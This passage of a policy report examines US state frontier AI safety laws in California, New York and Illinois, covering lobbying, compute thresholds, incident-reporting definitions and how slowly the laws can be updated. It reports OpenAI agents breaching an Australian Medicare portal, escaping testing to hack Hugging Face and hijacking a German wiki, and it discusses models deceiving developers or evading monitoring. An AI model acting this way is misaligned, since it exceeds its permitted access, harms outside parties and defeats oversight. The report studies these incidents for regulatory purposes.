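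Lapowsky points out that the two campaigns differ because residents of a state without a privacy law lack the rights it would give them, but once a frontier developer publishes a safety framework for California, everyone can read it. An identical law in a second state therefore adds little except another attorney general who can enforce it.

Reverse federalism is attractive to a part-time legislature because it requires almost no drafting and the largest companies will probably not fight the bill. The drawback is that a state that notices a fault in the template has a reason not to fix it. Strict matching would discourage improvements such as Utah's broader rule on stolen model weights, although Lehane accepts that states will sometimes add provisions to win votes. He also expects laws in Republican states to put more weight on children's safety, as Utah's HB 286 did.

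Lehane told Politico that OpenAI's lobbying had particular success in California and New York through their governors, whom he called "incredibly important" because they usually make the final decision. He said Governors Newsom and Hochul were especially worried that their states would lose AI business if their laws were too strict. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions. Calvin also says OpenAI influenced the bills. By his account, it worked to weaken both of California's and watered down New York's, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with SB 53.

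### Anthropic and the Massachusetts bill

Anthropic supported a stricter bill in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025 it was the only major AI company to publicly back SB 53, after spending $200,000 lobbying to influence the bill, according to the Public Press. In 2026 it backed the Illinois audits, and Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

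The company next backed a Massachusetts proposal that it called "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), leading developers would need independent evaluations of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The evaluators would assess the risks themselves, regardless of what the developer's own framework said. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a company's work.

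OpenAI objected that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and asked for the Illinois standard instead. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google, like OpenAI, disagreed with Anthropic about the bill.

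The state Senate passed the proposal on 24 July 2026 as part of an economic development bill, but the House version has no AI provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers had still not agreed in early December, and the bill will die if they don't finish by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while the proposal was pending (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*).

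AI companies also influence bills when they support strict rules. Anthropic may well believe that the risks justify such rules, but it would also benefit if they resembled its own practices and made rivals pay for testing that it already does. Legislators should probably check Anthropic's technical advice as carefully as OpenAI's.

### Campaign money

Leading the Future, the committee that attacked Bores, is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced $20 million for a related nonprofit in February 2026,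 according to WYSU (2026).

The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was over Bores, the RAISE Act's author, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, more than two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation.

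After that, AI super PACs mostly avoided close races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. Its largest expense in a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. All the AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 congressional seats, and Leading the Future finished with a little over $20 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

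The committees' win rates look much better than this. By summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But many of them were likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes a method the cryptocurrency industry used first, which is to give modest sums to likely winners and then cite the record to frighten everyone else. She finds that most of the crypto and AI spending in races that money could have changed went to losers.

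Nearly all of this money went into races for Congress, so it could affect state bills only indirectly, as a warning to people like Hochul. Spending on state races is smaller but more direct. Politico reported in May that super PACs funded by Meta and Google had put $10.7 million into ten races for the California Legislature, or about $1 million each. The same sum would go much further in a state like Montana, where a House district has about 11,000 residents. However, Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's HB 286, won his primary in June despite White House opposition to his bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

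<!-- Note to the editor: Workday's part in drafting state bills on AI in hiring is left out, because none of the pages covers it. The population of a Montana House district comes from general knowledge and needs a source. -->

### Did the companies write the rules?

New York's frontier AI law comes closest to having been written by companies. They asked for the text of California's SB 53, the governor proposed it almost word for word, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist now counts the result as a success. SB 53 had itself moved towards the industry's position just before it passed. Its starting point also came partly from the companies, since Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as codifying safety commitments that developers had already made voluntarily.

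But there is no public evidence that a company drafted any particular clause of the three laws, though this is weak evidence because California's correspondence is sealed. The industry's defeats are better evidence that it didn't write the laws. Trade groups failed to get the RAISE Act vetoed, the 72-hour deadline came back, and Illinois kept its audits over their objections. The companies also disagreed with one another, so the industry could hardly have written a single set of rules.

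A kinder interpretation is that companies supplied information legislators lacked, and some of this certainly happened. Bores got detailed comments on his drafts, Wiener's office credits Anthropic with technical help, and the Illinois amendments made a vague audit requirement more precise. Developers also know best what a report might reveal about their trade secrets, which could explain part of the change to California's whistleblower rules.

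Information does not explain the biggest changes, though. Legislators can choose between a $10 million penalty and a $1 million one without understanding how a model works. The New York sponsors understood the problem of stolen weights and had written a solution into their bill, but they still lost it.

Most of the evidence fits a third account, in which legislators weakened their bills to get them signed. After SB 1047 was vetoed, Wiener presented SB 53 to the Assembly committee as a "light touch" bill. Gounardes told the Public Press that the New York deal was a pragmatic compromise that he was happy with but did not consider final. One of Lapowsky's sources described the governor's position as "take it or leave it".

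Even on this account, the companies had influence, because they had helped shape the terms the governor would accept. A sponsor who expects a veto will concede whatever the governor wants, and the governor may want what the companies have asked for. Illinois is a partial comparison. The two leading developers endorsed the bill there before it reached the governor, and the legislature passed a requirement that California and New York had both dropped. This is only one case, and OpenAI might have fought a tougher audit, as it did in Massachusetts.

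All three legislatures are full-time, and more staff would probably not have saved the provisions cut from their bills, because the sponsors knew what they were giving up. The largest change to any of the bills came from the New York governor's office after the legislature had finished its work. A part-time legislature would bargain from a weaker position, since its members spend most of the year at other jobs while the governor and staff work full-time. A company that wanted to change a bill there might be able to go through the governor without persuading legislators.

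## Whether the enacted laws work as technical rules

California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws with nearly the same text, so the laws share most of their technical faults. They work fairly well where they only require a company to publish something, and are weakest on incident reporting. In 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into an Australian government portal, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and hijacked a German wiki. On the public facts, none of these events seems to have been reportable under these laws.

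### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

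Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Training it on a fifth fewer tokens would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, so the law would not cover it, though it would probably be almost as capable.

A model's advertised size can mislead, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a twentieth of its parameters for each token, training it would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold.

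The formula covers only the initial training on text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The statutes count reinforcement learning, so a developer has to add it to the total. But they don't specify whether to include the arithmetic the model uses to attempt the tasks or only the arithmetic that adjusts its weights, so two honest developers could calculate different totals for the same model.

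Neither the formula nor the statutes count the computation a model does when it is used. If the trillion-parameter model wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a question, that would take about 2 × 10^17 operations, or two billionths of the threshold. That reasoning might still turn a useless answer into an expert one.

A distilled model, meaning a small model trained on a larger one's output, is also likely to fall below the threshold. The statutes count the computation used for a model's original training run and any later changes to it, but a distilled model is a new model with its own weights. Training one with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations, 6 percent of the threshold, regardless of how much computation went into the larger model.

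### Counting the covered models

Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above the threshold as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

This count is now out of date, and it was probably too low even in May because developers often keep their training compute secret. The three models on the list all came out in 2025. None is from Anthropic or Google, which may only mean that Epoch lacked good estimates for their largest models.

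The laws don't help outsiders improve the count. According to the text in AGORA, the transparency report that developers must publish on their websites with each new frontier model has to include the website's address and the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not include training compute. California's criteria for revising the threshold favour definitions that outsiders can verify, and one extra line in the report giving training compute would have made the current definition much easier to check.

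From 2027, New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have registered with them. These will show which companies consider themselves covered, but not which of their models are, and most of the duties apply to particular models. For example, OpenAI is a frontier developer if it has ever trained a model above the threshold, but it must publish a transparency report only for new models that are also above it.

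Illinois also created a problem by shortening a definition. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The word "intends" makes the law apply from the first day of a training run. The same clause excludes a small company that downloads somebody else's frontier model and fine-tunes it, because that company has not used that much computing power itself.

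The Illinois General Assembly left out that clause. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, and a model still in training that has not yet reached 10^26 operations is arguably not a frontier model. The small company might also count as a frontier developer in Illinois, because the total for its fine-tuned model includes the original training run. A court would probably interpret the definition sensibly, but the California wording would have avoided the dispute.

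### Revenue, cost and distillation

The $500 million revenue test is easier to check than the compute threshold, because companies already keep accounts. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a model well above the compute threshold and sell almost nothing. It would then not need a safety framework or have to publish risk assessments.

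That start-up would still have to report critical safety incidents, but in all three states only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for failing to report them. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would not be fined under the frontier AI law itself, although an attorney general might be able to use a different law. This looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice, since there is little point in requiring a company to report incidents and then exempting it from the penalty.

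New York's original RAISE Act used the cost of computing instead of revenue. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost over $100 million to train at average cloud prices. This test is a problem because prices change. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. If the rent fell to $1, the same training would cost about $69 million and the law would no longer cover the model. The revenue test was probably an improvement in this respect.

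The original act's clause on distilled models was sensible but seriously flawed. It covered a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. CSIS suggests that legislators added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

But the act placed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. If a newcomer had distilled another developer's model for $6 million, the resulting model would have met the definition of a frontier model, but the newcomer would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have applied to the smaller models of companies the act already covered.

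It also depended on whether the small model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the large one, without explaining how to compare them. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so it would have missed a developer who used a large model to grade a small one's attempts during reinforcement learning. CSIS points out that other techniques might produce small, powerful models without any distillation.

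New York therefore did not give up a working rule when it dropped the clause. But the three enacted laws contain no substitute for it, so they do not cover a cheap model with dangerous abilities.

### Duties that outsiders can check

Most of the duties are fairly easy to carry out. A large frontier developer must describe how it handles ten subjects, including the security of its model weights, the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, and the risks from models it uses in-house.

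Developers write their own frameworks, and a weak framework is easier to comply with. The rule on changes makes this worse, because a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and disclose the change publicly four weeks later.

An outsider who compared the model with the published framework during those weeks would be using an outdated version. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would solve this, perhaps with an exception for emergencies.

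New York and Illinois fixed one weakness in the California text. All three laws let large developers send their summaries of in-house risks on "another reasonable schedule" instead of every three months. Under California's law the developer chooses that schedule and informs the state, while New York and Illinois require the state agency to agree to it.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

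All three laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but only one kind clearly allows the state to learn of a danger before it has hurt anyone.

Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts if it "results in death or bodily injury". A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, remove its safeguards and use it for months before anyone is hurt. Even then, the developer may never learn that its model was involved.

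California's legislators used broader wording elsewhere in the same statute. The chapter on whistleblowers defines a critical safety incident to include a theft of model weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property". Since the weights are themselves extremely valuable, that might cover almost any theft. But this definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection, and companies report incidents under the narrower definition.

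The laws also cover "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This most naturally means that more than 50 people have already died or been seriously injured, or that damage has passed $1 billion. The state would probably learn of such a disaster from news coverage. Legislators may have meant to include lesser harm from an event that could have become a catastrophe, but the text doesn't make that clear.

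Loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A single minor injury would be enough, which is a lower threshold than the one for catastrophic harm. But if a model copied itself to outside servers and evaded its developer for a week, the incident would not be reportable unless someone was hurt. None of the laws defines "loss of control".

The most useful clause makes a model reportable if it deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The exception for tests designed to provoke such deception is sensible, because a safety team would otherwise have to file a report whenever a test succeeded.

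Even this clause leaves much to the developer's judgement. It does not cover a model that deceives somebody other than its developer. It is also unclear whether a model that exploits a software flaw to escape from a test has used a "deceptive" technique.

The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so it adds less than it appears to. If thieves took a model's weights and announced that they would use the model to attack a hospital the next day, the theft would not yet meet that definition, and none of these laws would require the developer to warn anyone. Most developers would presumably give a warning anyway, but a legal deadline is meant for those that would not.

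According to the New York State Senate's text, the original RAISE Act instead defined a "safety incident" to include theft or escape of model weights, critical failure of technical controls, unauthorised use of a model, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Each counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

The phrase about autonomous behaviour was too broad on its own, since AI agents constantly do small things that nobody asked for, but the condition about evidence would have excluded nearly all of them. Some judgements about what counts as evidence of increased risk would still have been hard, much as they are under the deception clause now. Even so, requiring evidence of increased risk seems a better design than waiting for an injury.

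### The Medicare breach under the three laws

On 24 September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate data about health spending (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

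Coker dates the breach to June, while AsiaOne cites Albanese as dating it to 18 July. Even the later date is 68 days before the announcement, and Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. The government may have caused some of the delay, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

Suppose that the model behind the agent was above the compute threshold. If it wasn't, California merely encourages a report.

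| Kind of incident | What the laws require | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Death or bodily injury as a result | The agent accessed government files, not model weights |
| Catastrophic harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No sign of harm on anything like this scale |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
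| Deception | Deception of the developer, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | No public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI |

On these facts, OpenAI did not have to report the breach in California. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but they use the same four definitions, so the same breach in 2027 would not be reportable there either. Their 72-hour deadline applies only to reportable incidents.

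Only the deception clause leaves much doubt. The breach might have been reportable under it if OpenAI's internal records showed that the agent had hidden its activity from the company's monitoring. OpenAI would have been the first, and perhaps the only, party to make that judgement.

Under the original RAISE Act, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report. An agent's break-in at a government website suggests that some technical control has failed, and perhaps that the model could do the same to a more important target. But the company could still have argued that breaching a statistics portal was not evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties.

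The Hugging Face attack is a similar case. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. California's law did not cover the attack, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

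The German wiki incident shows why mandatory reports matter. A swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked the site earlier in the year, and Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees acknowledged having known about the swarm for weeks. Nolan finds that the incident closely resembled the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. An early report to a state office might have prompted someone to ask what OpenAI was doing to prevent a repeat, though the office would have needed staff who understood the answer.

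These were unplanned cases of AI agents attacking outside computers, which is close to what the laws' own definition of catastrophic risk describes. The laws are about catastrophes, and a hijacked wiki is not one. A state office also does not need to know about every misbehaving agent. But if the states want warning of a catastrophe, they should hear about events like these.

### SB 53's first year

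Nobody outside government can tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. The Attorney General must start producing similar summaries of whistleblower reports the same day. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

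In the best-documented complaint, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 in two ways. The law requires a published summary of risk assessments by the time a new frontier model is released, and it penalises a large developer that does not follow its own framework.

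This duty works as the legislators intended. A small organisation could compare what a company had promised with what it had published, and make a specific accusation without access to the company. But only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that could have to pay it.

In August, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses it of making deceptive claims about safety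 and developing models that could put the public at risk.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the accusation of deception resembles one of its rules. But public nuisance law is much older, and a state can investigate deception without a frontier AI law. The lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 works. It shows that an attorney general can obtain information that the law's incident reports would not have provided.

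Much depends on how officials apply the law, as the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) emphasises. But California's officials have limited power to fix problems in the wording of SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations that accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's own, but it has no general power under the law to clarify terms such as "loss of control". New York's new office will be able to make rules that clarify terms.

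### What Illinois auditors will check

The yearly Illinois audit checks compliance only with section 10 of the law, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from in-house use, and false statements. When assessing internal controls, the auditor must check whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The version of the bill that the Senate passed sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to have an audit.

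The audit does not cover the incident reports required by section 15. An auditor may look at the developer's procedures for handling incidents, because the framework has to describe them, but does not have to check whether the developer reported the incidents it should have. Oddly, Illinois will accept a federal scheme as a substitute for its own law only if that scheme's audits cover incident reporting, which the state's own audits do not have to do.

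The text is also inconsistent about who can see the full audit report. Developers must send the state a redacted copy. The next paragraph gives the state access to the report "with redactions, upon request", which adds almost nothing. Yet the open-records section protects any unredacted version the state holds, even though neither of those provisions gives the state a way to obtain one.

The original RAISE Act may explain the confusion. It gave New York officials access to a developer's safety protocol on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". Illinois has a similar provision but permits much wider redactions, including for trade secrets.

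A wrong section number could matter more. The open-records exemption covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but in the Illinois General Assembly's Senate-passed version the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 does not concern employees. If nobody corrected the numbering, a company might try to obtain a whistleblower's report through an open-records request. Other exemptions would probably protect the report, but a whistleblower should not have to depend on them.

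The law's wording supports TechNet's objection that private auditors have no national standards to apply. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase is familiar from financial auditing, where professional bodies have published detailed rules over many decades, but frontier AI safety has no comparable rules.

A compliance audit arguably needs fewer standards than an evaluation of whether a model is safe. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, published its changes on time and gave the responsible executive the power to stop a release.

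This answers much of the objection, but someone still has to decide what "substantially complied" means when a framework promises, for example, "appropriate" safeguards. Two competent auditors could disagree, and the company chooses which one to hire. The law forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

The access rules let a developer require auditors to read documents on its premises, and restrict note-taking and copying, in order to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. These precautions are reasonable for details of how a model might help someone make a weapon, but if a developer applied them to every document, an auditor would find it difficult to support a critical finding.

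New York does not require an audit. Secondary accounts disagree, but the New York State Senate's amended text is clear. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks. It must also disclose in its transparency reports how much outside evaluators were involved, but it could truthfully report that none were.

### The same problems in Europe

The European Union has had to solve most of these problems too, so comparing its rules with the state laws helps separate bad drafting from difficulties any legislature would face. Its AI Act places broadly worded duties on developers of the most powerful models, and a code of practice that companies can choose to sign fills in the detail. CSIS compares both with the state laws, although it wrongly lists Illinois's reporting deadline as 15 days instead of 72 hours.

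| | The three state laws | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the main duties | More than 10^26 operations, plus the revenue test | 10^25 operations |
| Models below the threshold | Not covered | The European AI Office can designate them |
| Reportable incidents | Mostly those that have already caused injury or catastrophic damage | Serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
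| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident |
| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois only | Outside evaluation of models under the code, with exceptions |

Training compute is a poor measure of a model's danger, which is a problem for the EU's rules as well as the states'. The EU's lower threshold would have put about 18 of the models on CSIS's list in its top tier, compared with three under the state laws, but it could still miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. The EU therefore lets its AI Office designate such a model directly. The states chose not to include an equivalent power in any of their laws.

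A shortage of qualified evaluators is also a general problem. The EU's code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it cannot find a suitable evaluator, or if the model is similar to another that is already considered safe enough. Illinois has no such exceptions, so a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor would apparently be breaking the law. The exceptions make the EU's rule easier to evade but also more realistic, because AI auditing hardly exists yet as a profession.

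The state laws compare worst on incident reporting. The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Medicare breach would arguably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on what "serious" means.

The EU's list also has weaknesses. It includes violations of fundamental rights, which a company may find very hard to recognise in the behaviour of a model with millions of users. The list might well produce the flood of trivial reports that California's expert working group warned about. Companies also have ten days to report a death, longer than New York or Illinois allows.

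Still, the EU's rules and the original RAISE Act both show that legislators can define an incident without requiring that someone be hurt. Deleting "that results in death or bodily injury" from each state law would make the theft of model weights reportable. That change alone would also make it reportable when an employee opened the wrong file. Legislators could avoid this by borrowing a condition from the laws' deception clause, so that a theft or break-in is reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

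## Keeping the laws up to date

Legislators could make the theft of model weights reportable by editing one clause, but only while they are in session. In Montana or North Dakota, the next regular session can be 20 months away. AI also changes faster than most states can pass a law, so it matters whether anyone besides the legislature has the authority and expertise to update the rules.

### How long a correction takes

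The wait is longest for a flaw that someone notices just after a session ends. Montana's legislators finished on 30 April 2025 and next meet in regular session in January 2027. They usually work until about the end of April, and a Montana law takes effect on 1 October unless the bill gives another date. A flaw noticed on 1 May 2025 would therefore last until 1 October 2027:

20 months until the next session + 4 months to pass a bill + 5 months until it takes effect = 29 months

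| State | Last regular session ended | Next session opens | Likely passage | Usual effective date | Longest ordinary wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | 30 April 2025 | January 2027 | April 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 29 months |
| North Dakota | 3 May 2025 | January 2027 | April or May 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 27 months |
| Utah | 6 March 2026 | January 2027 | March 2027 | Early May 2027 | 14 months |
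| California | 31 August 2026 | December 2026 | September 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 16 months |

Utah's part-time legislature is slightly better placed than California's full-time one to keep its laws up to date. Utah's laws normally take effect about 60 days after the session ends, while California's usually wait until January. But California's legislators can start work on a bill almost at once and have most of a year to examine it, while Utah's have 45 days. California's SB 53 took just under a year from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to taking effect.

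All four states have faster ways to update their laws. Montana's legislators can write an earlier date into a bill, which would save up to five months. In California, a bill with an urgency clause can take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A governor can also call a special session. Between sessions, committees in Montana and North Dakota can study a problem and have a bill ready for opening day, but they can't enact it.

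Montana already has a small technical error to fix in its Right to Compute Act, which gives the wrong number for a standard. The legislature has not held a regular session since it passed the act in spring 2025. On the usual calendar, correcting the number would take until October 2027, as would rewriting the whole law.

AI models have improved greatly in much less time than that. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Those eight months fell between regular sessions in Montana and North Dakota, and even Utah's longest wait is nearly twice as long.

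A law can remain sound as models score higher on tests. For example, a duty to publish a safety framework makes as much sense for a strong model as for a weak one. The parts that go out of date soonest are numbers, such as the compute threshold, and lists of specific events, such as the four kinds of critical safety incident.

Legislatures may also have reason not to revise laws too quickly. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. That makes sense if the legislature can act once it has the evidence.

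Siegel Singh (2026), in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, argues that states are often the most agile regulators, partly because their shorter legislative cycles let them correct laws more quickly. This may be true of Utah, but it is hard to see how it applies to a state whose legislature meets every second year.

Legislators also add delays. New York's RAISE Act passed in June 2025 but does not apply until January 2027, nearly 19 months later, and the audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028.

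### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Colorado's legislature meets every year, but replacing its 2024 AI Act took longer than Montana's 29 months. The act covered AI used in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance, so it was much broader than a frontier AI law. Companies that developed or used "high-risk" systems would have had to take reasonable care, assess the systems' impact every year and notify the Attorney General of algorithmic discrimination, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

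Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, with a start date of 1 February 2026. That left only one full regular session to improve it. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that legislators had been trying to revise the act since it was signed. They could not agree on changes in the 2025 regular session, or in a special session that August called mainly to deal with the budget. In the special session they agreed only to move the start date to 30 June 2026.

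Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Lowenstein Sandler notes that Attorney General Phil Weiser had also confirmed that he would not enforce the original act that summer while its replacement was pending.

Legislators finally passed a replacement, SB 189, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to compliancehub.wiki. Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to start. Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that the 2024 act will therefore never take effect.

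The replacement covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. It requires companies to disclose their use of these tools and keep records, but drops the original law's duty of care and yearly impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the new law's start date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. That is more than 31 months after Polis signed the original.

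This delay had little to do with the legislative calendar, since legislators had several chances to act and couldn't agree. The distant start date left time to correct mistakes, but it probably also made agreement harder, because companies had no duties in the meantime and so opponents lost nothing from postponement.

Colorado's experience is weak evidence that the 2024 act was technically unsound. Critics complained that the act would stifle innovation, which is mostly an objection to how much it required. But Colorado's experience suggests that the Illinois audits are vulnerable, because opponents have until 2028 to weaken or postpone them.

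### Ways to update the rules without a new statute

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Elected legislators still make the decision, and the yearly advice makes it harder for them to forget about the definitions, but the process is slow. The department closed public comments for its first review on 1 June 2026. If legislators acted on its report in 2027, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after comments closed.

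OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, too late for anyone to mention the attack in those comments. Doing so might have made no difference, because the yearly review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, the definition that most needs work.

The Office of Emergency Services' first summary of reported incidents is due on the same day as the department's recommendations, so the department may have to finish its review without that summary. But the text in AGORA allows the office to share individual reports with other state agencies.

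The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* credits the yearly review with offering "definitional adaptability", but this overstates what the review can do, since it can only produce advice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law "lacks updateability". But the group also notes that many state legislatures, including California's, pass hundreds of substantive bills a year, and a legislature that busy can at least act on a yearly report. In Montana, where the legislature meets every other year, a report due each January would arrive at the start of a session one year and a full year before the next session the following year.

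**Agency rules.** New York leaves more to an agency, a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office has broad authority to make rules and may add reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York agencies normally have to take comments on a proposed rule for at least 60 days, so the office could put a new rule into force within months.

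The office could arguably use this power to make developers report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, a requirement that State Senator Andrew Gounardes could not get into the statute. It probably could not change the compute threshold, because the legislature wrote that number into the statute.

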